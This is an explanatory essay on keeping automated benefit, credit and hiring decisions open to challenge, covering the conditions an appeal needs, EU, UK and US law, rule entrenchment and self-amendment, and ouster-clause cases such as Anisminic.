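# Keeping automated decisions open to challenge: limits on a system's power to change the rules of its own review

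## What a challenge to an automated decision needs, and how it can be taken away

Public bodies and companies use software to decide who gets a benefit, a loan or a job interview. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines, as when an official signs the software's output and rarely departs from it. The operator is the public body or company that uses the software, and the system is the software together with its operator.

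Automated decision systems make mistakes, and the person affected is often the first to notice. Contestability means that this person can have the decision reviewed and, if it is wrong, changed. The principle is that neither the software nor its operator may remove the conditions that make a challenge possible. An operator can remove them openly by rewriting its appeal rules, or without much thought by revising its criteria, deleting old files or letting appeals become so slow that people give up.

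A decision rule, such as a criterion, a threshold, or the weights of a model, determines the outcome of a case. A challenge rule, such as a deadline or a fee, determines whether and how someone can contest that outcome. Rule-change power is the legal or technical ability to alter either kind of rule, and an operator may well hold it over both.

A hypothetical housing-benefit agency makes 120,000 automated decisions a year, of which 24,000 are refusals. Refused applicants have 30 days to appeal, and 6% of them do. Of those 1,440 appeals, 40% succeed, so 576 people a year get a refusal reversed. Nobody reviews the other 22,560 refusals, so nobody knows how many are wrong. If 40% of all refusals were wrong, the total would be 9,600 a year. The true number is lower if people with strong cases appeal more often, and higher if the people the agency treats worst are the least able to appeal.

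### Contesting a decision, explaining it, and advising on the next one

Suppose the agency refuses a woman's claim because its file still counts the wages of a partner who has moved out. She needs someone to accept that the partner has left, correct the file and pay her from the date of the refusal. With an explanation, she would learn only why she was refused, which is that household income was above the limit. Recourse means showing her what she could change to get another outcome, but here that would only be how far to bring the income down before applying again.

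The philosophers Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. They add that advice on recourse presumes both sides cooperate and accept the decision as sound, whereas a challenge is adversarial and the operator may have reasons to hide the error. They define contestability narrowly, as only the information a person can use to demand that the operator revoke a decision. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, also include the avenues for a challenge and the processes for reviewing it. They studied 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics, whose writers disagreed about what contestability is but largely thought it needed the same processes as a challenge to a human decision.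 The wider definition is more useful to a designer, because people can't use the information to change a decision unless they have somewhere to take it.

It helps to be exact about what "wrong" means. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give a formal version. Let y be the fact the operator cares about, say whether an applicant will repay a loan (1 for yes, 0 for no). Let x be the applicant's true features, p(x) the true probability that y = 1 given those features, and τ the threshold above which the operator has chosen to approve. Three decisions then come apart:

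- the normatively correct decision, which equals y;
- the epistemically correct decision, which is to approve exactly when p(x) > τ;
- the actual decision, which is to approve when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the operator's estimated model and x̃ the features it has on file.

A decision is normatively contestable when it differs from y, and epistemically contestable when it differs from what p(x) > τ would give. Housing benefit is simpler than lending because entitlement depends less on prediction, but errors enter at the same points. For the woman with the absent partner, x̃ differs from x. The formalism deliberately leaves out disputes over whether τ, or the whole aim, is defensible. Benefit claimants do raise those disputes, and a good appeal process must allow for them.

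Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanation tools, such as counterfactuals (inputs that would have changed the result) and LIME (a method that estimates how much each feature mattered near a given case), provide weak grounds for reversing a decision. Even combined with sound common sense, these tools show only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. She has better grounds if equally well-supported models disagree about her, recorded facts about her are wrong, or the operator ignored evidence that would have settled the matter.

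Huang and Grote see somewhat more value in counterfactuals. For them, an applicant has a case if changing only her race would have changed the result. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how much evidence each paper requires. Huang and Grote ask for enough to trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough to overturn the decision. Both papers imply that an operator can explain every decision and still leave people without usable grounds for a challenge. Huang and Grote add that the features useful for contesting a decision (race, sex, age) are mostly ones a person cannot change, while recourse involves only features she can change, so one explanation will rarely serve both purposes.

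### The seven conditions of challenge

A challenge needs notice, reasons, records, timely and affordable access, a known standard, an independent reviewer and a remedy. It can fail if just one of these is taken away.

A challenge first requires notice, because the deadline can run even if the applicant doesn't know about the decision. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a US research group, that some American states using algorithms didn't tell people a decision had been made, explained it inadequately or gave too little information about how to appeal. If an applicant to the housing agency first hears of her refusal on day 31, she has missed the 30-day deadline and can't challenge the refusal, even if it was badly wrong.

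Unless she is given reasons, she can object to the decision but can't explain what is wrong with it. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK data-protection regulator, requires information about the particular outcome and does not accept a repeat of the general privacy notice. It asks operators to include the factors that contributed and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. Disclosing the use of outside data matters because the operator chooses which true reasons to give. Huang and Grote discuss other philosophers' warning about "explanation hacking", where a decision-maker picks from many true counterfactuals the ones that suit it. The housing agency could truthfully tell the woman that she would have qualified with another child in the household, without mentioning her former partner's wages.

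Records let a reviewer see what happened. A decision record is the stored account of one decision: its inputs, the version of the rules, the reasons, the authority for it and how to challenge it. If the agency keeps only the outcome, a reviewer has to rerun the case on today's data and software. That shows whether the woman would get the benefit now, not whether the agency was right to refuse her in March. In its draft, the ICO asks for an audit trail of the key decision points and for the reviewer to have the original facts.

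Access has to be affordable and timely. Lyons and colleagues name cost, delay and ignorance of one's rights as the barriers that keep people out of court. They also describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many had found no instructions for appealing, and some never got an answer. A benefits agency can fail in the same ways, and losing rent money is more serious than losing a post. The ICO's draft requires an operator to act on a request within one month but allows two more if the case is complex, and someone with rent due may lose her home in those three months.

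A known standard gives the reviewer something to measure the decision against. Freiesleben and colleagues want to hold operators to their own principles and chosen threshold. This is attractive because most disputes never reach a court, but it works only if the operator fixed the standard before the case and sticks to it. If the operator can say afterwards that the standard was whatever the software did, no refusal can be wrong by that standard.

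The reviewer is the person or body that hears the challenge. The ICO asks for a reviewer who is trained, has the discretion and authority to change the decision, and considers new evidence as well as old. But the UK safeguard is human intervention "on the part of the controller", which in practice can mean the operator's own staff, and Lyons and colleagues report that guidance on the EU rule likewise suggests an internal review. An internal reviewer can correct a mistyped income, but is harder to rely on when the challenge requires finding fault with software that the reviewer's own director bought.

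A remedy changes the outcome to reflect the finding. For the woman, this means back payment as well as a corrected file. If the reviewer can only make recommendations, she may get neither.

### Three ways of losing them

An operator can change the challenge rules directly. For example, an agency might cut the deadline for filing a challenge from 30 days to 10, charge a fee, or move appeals from an outside tribunal to its own unit. Legislatures have gone further with ouster clauses, statutory provisions that try to exclude court review. A direct change at least leaves a dated text that opponents can cite.

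Changes that weaken appeals as a side effect are harder to catch, because the appeal rules stay the same. For example, the agency might replace its published income limit with a score that predicts the risk of overpayment. Applicants would still have the 30 days, the form and the tribunal. But an applicant who could once reply that her income figure was wrong would now face a score with no fixed relation to any fact she can dispute. She would no longer have a known standard to appeal against and would get few of the reasons for the decision, yet everyone inside the agency would have discussed the project as an improvement in accuracy. Self-revising software, which changes its own decision rules in use without a person approving each change, can have the same effect without any such project.

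The ability to challenge a decision can erode in practice without any rule change. Staff leave and replies take longer, the phone line closes, the appeal form moves behind a login that many applicants don't have, and a routine clean-up deletes the input data before the tribunal asks for it. Suppose that, as a result, the share of refused applicants who appeal falls from 6% to 3%, while 40% of appeals still succeed. The agency now receives 720 appeals and reverses 288 refusals, so its annual report shows half as many mistakes even though its software has not improved.

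Locking the appeal rules prevents only direct changes to them. Side effects and erosion can still weaken people's ability to challenge decisions. These seldom require bad intentions, so good intentions do little to prevent them.

### Why a rule that removes the challenge protects itself

Most bad rules can be corrected. Suppose the agency wrongly counts student loans as income. Refused students appeal, some of them win, and after enough reversals somebody at the agency fixes the rule. The ICO recommends that operators monitor the results of human reviews, because frequent reversals may point to a fault in the system.

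Now suppose the agency declares that refusals based on income data are final. This rule removes the appeal that people harmed by it could have used to contest it. It also stops the reversals that would have shown the agency that the rule was a mistake. A bad rule about challenges can therefore suppress the kind of complaints that tend to get a bad decision rule corrected.

This is a matter of degree, because courts, ombudsmen, journalists and elections remain, and any of them may undo what the agency did. But they are slower and more expensive than an appeal, and they often depend on the same notices and records that the agency may have stopped producing.

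The principle does not require an operator to keep a clumsy appeal process, which can be a result of entrenchment (making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules). It forbids removing the conditions a challenge needs, so an agency could still extend the time to appeal from 30 days to 60. Trades are harder to judge, such as shortening the time to appeal to 20 days in return for a decision within a week. Whether that improves access depends on which applicants would miss the new deadline, and the agency has an obvious interest in the answer.

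The idea that an interested party should not settle such a question is old. Lawyers call it *nemo iudex in causa sua*, meaning that nobody may be judge in their own cause. In *Dr Bonham's Case* of 1610, the English judge Edward Coke objected that London's College of Physicians was both judge and party, since it punished unlicensed doctors and kept half of the fines. The reason behind the maxim also applies to an agency that writes the procedure and leaves the judging to others, although the wording, read strictly, disqualifies a judge and does not obviously cover such an agency. If the agency sets a three-day deadline for challenges, it wins most of its disputes without a hearing.

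In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit gave a broader argument for keeping decisions open to challenge. He treats freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not it ever does so, which means that even a slave whose master is kind is dominated. The state protects people from domination by one another, but whoever controls its laws, agencies and courts can use them to dominate others. These instruments should therefore be hard for the people who hold them to manipulate. Pettit's conditions for this are government by general laws, powers spread over several bodies, and some protection of basic law against the current majority. Officials will still have discretion under these conditions, so he adds that citizens must be able to contest what officials decide. To do so, citizens need a basis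 for objecting, a channel for the objection and a forum that hears it properly.

On this view, the power to remove a challenge is a defect even if it is never used. If the director of the housing agency can switch off appeals with a memo, her applicants are worse off today, even if she is scrupulous and never sends it. An operator's good record therefore does not meet this demanding standard. The argument fits some operators better than others, because Pettit was writing about the instruments of the state. Although he also counted private power as a source of domination, he looked mainly to the state to restrain it. His argument therefore supports legal limits on what a lender may do to its complaints process more directly than it supports the idea that a lender should govern itself by republican principles.

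### Where a right to contest exists now

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the operator relies on the person's consent or on a contract, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Public agencies usually act under a statute instead. Article 22(2)(b) requires that statute to contain suitable safeguards, but it does not name a right to contest among them. If the housing agency were in the EU, its applicants would have to look first to national benefits law for a right to appeal.

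The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would change Article 22's test for when automation is necessary for a contract. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that a company could then justify automation by the way it had designed its service. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that talks with the European Parliament would begin only once its members had their own position. The existing Article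 22 applies until those talks produce a law.

The United Kingdom rewrote its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22C of the UK GDPR now requires operators to give people information about solely automated significant decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the decision. The duty does not depend on consent or contract, so it applies more clearly to public agencies than Article 22(3) does. It does not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, so it excludes some that software largely determines.

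The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) summarises Article 86 as letting people ask what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that had certain significant effects on them, and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including eligibility for public benefits. It helps people get the reasons for a decision, but it doesn't provide a reviewer or a remedy.

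The starting date of Article 86 is now open to dispute. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Omnibus, postpones the classification rules and main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but does not postpone Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general application date is still 2 August 2026, so on the plain text Article 86 already applies. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the classification rules do not apply until December 2027, so an operator could argue that nobody can invoke the right before then. Public authorities have a further argument for software already in service, because the amended Act gives them until 2 August 2030 to make those systems comply.

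The United States has no general federal right of this kind. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process, which, as Lyons and colleagues note, generally includes the ability to contest a decision. That requirement binds governments, while the federal rules for private operators vary by sector. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, for instance, lets people dispute inaccurate entries in their credit files. California's privacy regulations, with compliance due from January 2027, let consumers opt out of certain significant automated decisions. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision, so the business chooses whether consumers can appeal.

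## Listing who can change each condition of challenge, and limiting that power

A legal right to contest a decision does little good if a database administrator can delete the file that the challenge depends on. An operator may not know who can do this, because the permission is probably recorded on a settings page and not in anyone's job description. Anyone who wants to limit the power to change the rules of review first has to find out who holds it.

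### Making the inventory

For each of the seven conditions of challenge, the inventory records who can change it, how fast, whether people outside the operator would see the change, and whether anyone could undo it.

A good way to start the inventory is to trace one real refusal from the software's output to the payment the applicant would receive after a successful appeal. Along the way, the applicant depends on a letter, a form, a stored file and a payment run. For each of these, the person making the inventory lists everyone who could have changed it at the time. The organisation chart is a poor guide because it shows legal authority but not technical ability. The policy might allow only the director to shorten how long the agency keeps files, while eleven people know the password needed to do it. All eleven belong in the inventory, as do outside suppliers, and the software itself if it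 can revise its own rules.

It also helps to ask when each item last changed and who approved the change. If nobody can find out, even the agency's own staff cannot see changes to that item.

The question "Can anyone undo it?" needs separate answers for the setting and for the people the change affected. The housing-benefit agency refuses 2,000 applications a month. Suppose an officer tidying up the refusal letter removes the paragraph about appeals, and nobody notices for three months. At the usual rates, 360 of the 6,000 people refused in that time would have appealed and 144 would have won. If the omission halves the appeal rate, 72 people lose money they would have recovered. Restoring the paragraph takes a minute, but most of them will already have missed the 30-day deadline to appeal.

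Letter templates are one of several powers that are easy to overlook:

- A log retention setting is a single number, and someone may lower it to save on storage without thinking about appeals at all.
- A vendor update can change the standard phrases that the software uses as reasons, for every customer on the same night.
- Terms of service matter mostly for private operators. A lender that can rewrite its terms by posting a new version can put a deadline for complaints in them.
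- Whoever defines "decision" controls whether there is anything to appeal. A letter headed "provisional assessment" can stop someone's rent money just as well as a letter headed "refusal".

For the hypothetical agency, the finished inventory might look like this:

| Condition | Who can change it, and how | How fast | Would applicants see it? | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
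| Notice | Communications officer, by editing the letter template | Minutes | Only by comparing old and new letters | The template, yes; missed deadlines, only by reopening cases |
| Reasons | Software supplier, by changing the standard phrases | Overnight | No | Yes, if the agency can restore the old version and reissue letters |
| Records | Database administrator, by shortening the retention setting | Minutes, with deletion the same night | No | No, once the backups have gone |
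| Timely, affordable access | Director, by amending the appeal policy; web manager, by moving the form behind a login | A week; an afternoon | The policy, yes; the login, only when it stops them | Yes for later applicants |
| Known standard | Policy unit, by replacing the income limit with a risk score; supplier, by changing how the software counts income | Months; overnight | The new score, yes; the new way of counting, no | Yes, if someone kept the old version |
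| Independent reviewer | Head of operations, by relabelling refusals as "provisional assessments", which the tribunal cannot hear | A day | They see the label but not what it does | Yes, though cases in the meantime never reach the tribunal |
| Remedy | Finance manager, by capping back payments in the payment software | An afternoon | Only if they win | Yes, by paying the arrears |

Limits are most urgent for changes that are fast, invisible and permanent, even though the people who can make them may be fairly junior and mean no harm. The database administrator can permanently delete the files in a few minutes without anyone outside knowing, whereas the director needs a week to cut the appeal period, and any housing adviser would notice.

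### Who decides what counts as a decision

Whoever can define "decision" can remove all seven conditions at once, because an operator that has made no decision owes nobody notice, reasons or an appeal. The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders and other businesses. A lender turned down a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and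 that its contractual partners made the decisions.

The lender could also argue that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to it, because the article covers only solely automated decisions. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, explains that a bank employee formally made the final decision, so a human had intervened. SCHUFA could argue that its automated scoring decided nothing. If both were right, Article 22 applied to neither of them. According to Noguera, companies had generally understood that a human at the last step kept them outside the article.

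The judges rejected this division by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The judges concluded that the score significantly affected OQ because the German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. So where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that produces it is making an automated decision. They reasoned that a narrower reading would invite circumvention and leave a gap, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not.

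The judgment also helps people who deal with public agencies. Article 22(2)(b) does not mention a right to contest, but the Court of Justice of the European Union read it together with the GDPR's preamble and held that the safeguards it requires include at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to challenge the decision. An EU housing agency acting under a statute therefore has less freedom than the article's wording alone suggests.

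But the test depends on how strongly the lender relies on the score, and the judges set no percentage. A bank that departed from the score in a fifth of cases, or combined three scores from three suppliers, would have a better argument than OQ's bank. The remedy was also slow. OQ complained to the data-protection authority in October 2018, and the ruling came in December 2023. It only answered a question from the German court, which still had to decide her case.

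The agency's head of operations can relabel refusals in a day, so it is safer to define a decision in advance by its effect, as any output that in practice determines whether someone gets the benefit, whatever it is called in the letter. Noguera expects the Court's reasoning to apply to housing, so an agency that adopted this definition would probably be meeting a legal requirement early.

### Three tiers of rules

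Once the agency knows who can change what, it can choose how hard each change should be. Three tiers are enough:

- Changes nobody inside the operator may make. These remove a condition of challenge altogether, for example by ending appeals, deleting a decision record while an appeal is still possible, or stopping the reviewer from changing the outcome.
- Changes that need consent from outside. These make a challenge harder for some people, or trade one advantage for another. Shortening the deadline in return for faster rulings belongs here, and so does replacing the income limit with a risk score.
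- Changes that need only notice, given early enough for people to object. Clearer wording, an additional way to file an appeal and a longer deadline all belong here.

Changes can be sorted by what happens if the person making them is mistaken or is protecting the agency. If a new letter is confusing, applicants can still appeal and the tribunal will hear about the confusion, but if a change ends appeals, nobody will hear about that through the tribunal.

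Someone outside the organization can still change a condition listed as one that "nobody inside" can change. A statute can set minimum conditions for a public agency, and the legislature can change them, sometimes through a power it has given a minister. A private lender may have to ask a regulator or an industry ombudsman to hold the power instead.

The economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, divided rules into three tiers: constitutional rules about who holds authority, operational rules for daily business, and collective-choice rules in between. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) applies this distinction to populations of AI agents. It fits the agency only roughly. Lowering a retention setting can destroy the evidence for every pending appeal, even though the setting seems purely operational. A setting's tier therefore has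 to depend on what changing it would do.

Choosing who should give the outside consent is harder. Mei and Broyde (2025) argue in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* that tenant councils, tribal governments and other local institutions should be able to authorise or reject algorithmic tools within their own domains. They draw on early modern Reformed political thought, in which people subject to a power must authorise its use. A veto over whole tools is more than the middle tier needs, but a tenants' council does have members whom a bad appeal rule would harm. It may still represent refused applicants poorly, since some of them have no tenancy. The appeal tribunal knows the procedure better but might welcome a rule that reduced its caseload. Asking both is slower, but then neither body's own interest settles the matter.

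### Repealing the protection first

Suppose the agency writes its tiers into three rules:

1. A refused applicant may appeal within 30 days.
2. Nobody may repeal rule 1.
3. The director may amend or repeal any rule by signed memo, unless another rule forbids it.

If rule 1 grants appeals and rule 2 protects rule 1 from repeal, but nothing protects rule 2, the director can end appeals with two memos. She repeals rule 2 on Monday and rule 1 on Tuesday, and neither memo breaks a rule in force when she signs it.

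Constitutional lawyers call this manoeuvre double amendment, and *A Fossilised Constitution?* (da Silva, 2004) examines it in Brazilian law. Article 60(4) of Brazil's constitution forbids amendments aimed at abolishing the federal state, the vote, the separation of powers or individual rights, but it does not expressly forbid amendments to Article 60(4) itself. The Brazilian jurist Ferreira Filho concluded that the legislature could amend the article and then abolish anything it had protected.

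Da Silva thinks this is a mistake. The legislature gets its power to amend from the higher authority that made the constitution, and no authority can remove limits that a higher one has placed on it. Otherwise a president could expand his own powers whenever the constitution didn't forbid it. The protecting clause is therefore protected by implication, and saying so explicitly, as the constitution of the German state of Hesse does, is redundant. The argument works well for an agency whose appeal rules come from a statute, but it doesn't protect applicants if the director wrote rule 2 herself, because then no higher authority set the limit.

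Even where a higher authority did set it, relying on implication is risky. The philosopher Peter Suber describes an example from New Mexico in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. One section of the amending article in the state's 1911 constitution provides that only a constitutional convention may change another section. In 1970 the state's attorney general advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal the protecting section without a convention. In Suber's analysis, that section, like rule 2, protected the other section but not itself. It survived because attempts to repeal it failed in 1965, 1970 and 1971, which had little to do with its drafting. Suber calls the legal evidence tenuous because it consists of a few attorney general's opinions that other such opinions contradict.

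New Mexico's legislators may also have changed the protected section without editing its text. A 1964 amendment to a different article limited the legislature in even-numbered years to a list of subjects that did not include constitutional amendments. One attorney general concluded that this had changed the protected section by implication. His successor agreed that the legislature could propose amendments only in odd-numbered years but denied that the section had changed. The legislature still proposed eight amendments in 1970. At the agency, relabelling refusals as provisional assessments could similarly change the effect of rule 1 without changing its wording.

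Suber gives a model clause that covers itself: "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended." The agency's rule 2 could forbid anyone inside the agency to repeal or weaken rule 1, rule 2 itself, or the definitions either rule uses.

### Whether a rule can govern its own amendment

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that rules governing their own amendment make sense. Suber's *Self-Application* sets out Ross's 1969 argument, which can be applied to a simplified version of the agency's rule 3, under which a change is valid if and only if the director signs it. Suppose the director signs a new rule 3 that gives this power to the tribunal.

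1. A change is valid if and only if the director signs it (old rule 3).
2. The director has signed the new rule 3.
3. Therefore the new rule 3 is valid, and a change is valid if and only if the tribunal consents.

The two premises are consistent, but the conclusion contradicts the first. No valid inference leads from consistent premises to a conclusion that contradicts one of them. Ross held that legal change has to follow a valid inference, so an amending rule cannot lawfully replace itself with one that conflicts with it. On his account, this is true even if the old and new rules never apply at the same time, because the new rule gets its validity from the old one, which must therefore be among the premises.

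If Ross were right, the director could neither loosen the rule on amendments nor tighten it by bringing in the tribunal. Suber accepts that the contradiction is real but denies that it matters legally. He counts 47 American states that have used an amending clause to amend itself, and no court has struck down any of those changes. He concludes that law is what people accept as law. This is the better account of how institutions behave, but it is a problem for a designer, because if the agency's staff and the courts accept the director's two memos, appeals are over, however carefully rule 2 was worded.

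Ross also argued that sentences referring to themselves are meaningless, an objection that applies directly to a clause that protects itself. Clark reports in *Self Amendment Paradox* that Ross considered partial self-reference no better than total self-reference. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that a clause forbidding amendment of a whole section, itself included, has a definite meaning because it also refers to other things. Suber thinks Hart is clearly right. An agency official would almost certainly understand the revised rule 2.

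Hart distinguished continuing power, which cannot limit itself for the future, from self-embracing power, which can. If the director's power is continuing, her promise never to abolish appeals does not bind her successor, or even the director herself next year. Because it may not be clear which kind she has, it is safer to put the protecting clause somewhere she has no power to amend, such as a statute, the tribunal's own procedure or an agreement that only a regulator can release her from. This also supplies the higher authority that da Silva's argument requires.

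### Choosing the cost of each change, and who enforces it

Even a well-placed clause doesn't enforce itself, and the database administrator may never read it. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, proposes a way to make such rules take effect. The paper considers an office building where software agents acting for the electricity grid, the building's operator and the tenants negotiate over heating and cooling. The tenants have a problem similar to the one in housing benefit, since other parties' software could agree to something the tenants can't easily reverse.

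Ghoroghi calls entrenchment a "design variable", meaning that the designer chooses which rules go in which tier and how hard each one is to amend. An ordinary rule changes when the parties it binds agree and the system logs their consent. An entrenched rule changes only with notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature. In the example, the summer comfort range of 21 to 26°C is ordinary, and the tenants' agent may relax it by one degree in return for payment. A ceiling of 28°C in occupied rooms is entrenched because it protects people who are not in the negotiation and may tolerate heat badly.

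Every command from the agents to the equipment must pass through a separate piece of software, the verifier. On a hot afternoon, the grid's agent requests a cut of 120 kW. The operator's agent offers 150 kW, because a bigger cut earns more, and plans to let the building warm up. The verifier predicts 27.5°C on the top floor, or 28.5°C with its one-degree margin of error, and blocks the command. The operator's agent then proposes 120 kW with some cooling beforehand. This lowers the worst case to 27.9°C, so the verifier allows the command, 47 seconds after the grid's request. An operator who thinks a refusal is wrong can appeal to human auditors, who examine the verifier's calibration record.

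Blocking an action has an advantage over punishing it, because a penalty would still have allowed the overheated hour. Ghoroghi reserves blocking for harms that are immediate, affect people who cannot renegotiate, and can be checked in time. Carbon emissions are harder to predict for a single event, so Ghoroghi has them audited afterwards.

The agency could divide its own rules in much the same way. A release check could block any refusal letter that lacks the paragraph on appeals, and any deletion job on a case still open to appeal. Either check takes a few lines of code, and the first would have protected the 72 people who lost money because a template was tidied up. Software is much less able to judge whether reasons are adequate or a reviewer is independent, so people need to audit those conditions. Ghoroghi concedes that the example does not show whether the method extends beyond rules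 that sensors can check. The proposal is a research agenda with illustrative numbers, and it has not been tested in a trial.

The people constrained by the enforcing software must also be unable to change it. Ghoroghi points out that entrenchment is meaningless if someone can silently alter the enforcement layer, and wants every amendment to that layer recorded under version control. The release check therefore also belongs in the agency's inventory. If the database administrator can switch it off, it protects only against accidents. Someone who answers to the tribunal could hold the password instead.

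Requiring the consent of every class of party is harder to copy. Ghoroghi worries that tenants will depend on software agents they did not commission. Refused applicants have no agent, and the agency should not choose who speaks for them.

### The risk of preserving a bad procedure

The usual objection to entrenchment is that it preserves mistakes along with protections. France's declaration of rights of 1793, based on Condorcet's ideas, held that one generation cannot subject later ones to its laws. *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* recalls that nobody ever amended the Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution. The states eventually replaced the whole document, so making rules too hard to change may lead people to bypass them. Törnberg likewise argues that people and agents adapt to the rules of AI institutions in ways the designers did not expect, so someone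 has to watch the effects and revise the rules.

An agency could easily lock in a silly rule. Suppose it had entrenched a requirement that appeals be filed on a signed paper form, because that seemed to guarantee access at the time. Applicants who do everything on their phones would still have to file on paper.

Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, agrees that it is undemocratic for one generation to bind its successors irrevocably, but adds that ignoring a protective clause the people have ratified is arguably just as undemocratic. That reply is weaker for an agency, because its applicants ratified no such clause. A better reply is that entrenchment can work in only one direction. A floor can bar the agency from removing a condition of challenge while still letting it expand one. For example, the agency could start accepting appeals by phone as well as on paper just by giving notice.

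An agency that wants to be able to improve its appeals should state in the clause that the floor can be raised but not lowered. Some Brazilian writers have argued that the implied limits on constitutional amendment work in only one direction, so a legislature may raise the majority needed for future amendments but not lower it. Da Silva answers that if the limit rests on the principle of hierarchy, that no authority may alter its own bounds, it applies in both directions whatever the content of the change.

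If every improvement became part of the floor, an extension of the deadline from 30 days to 60 could never be reversed, and a cautious director would not try it. If the floor stays at 30 days, she can try the longer deadline and reverse it if necessary. Some applicants would then lose the extra month, but they would still have the 30 days the rule guaranteed.

Adding steps or information to the review process can make a decision harder to challenge. A compulsory internal review before the tribunal may give the applicant another chance to win, but waiting for it may cost her two months of rent. Twelve more pages of explanation can make the deadline hard to find. The agency should get outside consent for any addition that an applicant must complete or read before she can reach the reviewer, but it need only give notice of additions she is free to ignore.

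Defining the floor by what it must achieve avoids most of the trouble with the paper form. For example, the rule could require that an applicant be able to start an appeal free of charge through a channel she already uses. That requirement would still apply if the technology changed. But it is vaguer than "a signed paper form", so people will disagree about whether a new arrangement meets it. If the director settles those disagreements, she regains much of the power that the rule took from her. The inventory should therefore include the power to interpret the floor, and the tribunal or another body outside the agency should hold that power.

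## What courts have done when governments tried to close off review

In 1968 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide whether a public body could make the final decision on the limits of its own powers, as an ouster clause seemed to allow.

### Reading the clause narrowly

The company later called Anisminic owned a mining property in Egypt that it valued at more than £4 million. Egypt seized the property during the Suez crisis of 1956 and authorised its sale to an Egyptian organisation, TEDO, the next year. In 1959 Egypt paid the British government £27.5 million to settle claims like Anisminic's, and a statutory body, the Foreign Compensation Commission, decided who would get a share. The rules required any "successor in title" to the original owner to be British. The commission regarded TEDO as Anisminic's successor and rejected the company's main claim. Anisminic argued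 that successors were irrelevant when the original owner made the claim.

The commission's governing Act provided that its determination of a claim "shall not be called in question in any court of law". Lord Reid, in the House of Lords' *Anisminic Ltd v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1968), got past those words in four steps:

1. Judges must read an ouster clause strictly. If it can bear two meanings, they choose the one that keeps the courts open.
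2. "Determination" could mean anything that looks like a determination, or only a legally valid one.
3. On the second meaning, a person who shows that a determination is void is not questioning a determination, because there isn't one.
4. The commission had based its decision on a matter that the rules gave it no right to consider. Its determination was therefore void, and the clause did not protect it.

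Reid used the example of a forged order to show why the second meaning was better. If the clause covered everything that purported to be a determination, a court would have to treat the forgery as valid. The commission also argued that interpreting the rules was part of its job, and Reid answered that it could not be the one to determine the limits of its own powers.

According to Administrative Law Matters' *Teaching Anisminic in a Foreign Language*, the judges called the determination a "nullity" to avoid giving effect to the clause, which protected the citizen's access to the High Court and that court's ability to hold public bodies to the law.

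Reid left the commission some room for error. A body that answers the question it was given, in good faith and by a fair procedure, is entitled to answer it wrongly. Suppose the same clause protected the housing-benefit agency. If an official wrongly concluded that an applicant's partner still lived with her, the refusal would probably stand, because the agency's task under the rules is to decide who lives in the household. But a court could step in if the official refused her because the partner might come back, when the only relevant question under the rules is who lives there now. Later judges found this distinction hard to maintain and came to treat a decision based on any error of law as no decision at all.

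The Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about surveillance by the British intelligence agencies. Its statute was worded to shield all its decisions from the courts, "including decisions as to whether they have jurisdiction". The campaign group Privacy International wanted to challenge the tribunal's ruling that a minister could issue a warrant for a whole class of property. Two lower courts held that the clause prevented them from hearing the case. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, by four judges to three, in *R (on the application of Privacy International) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2019).

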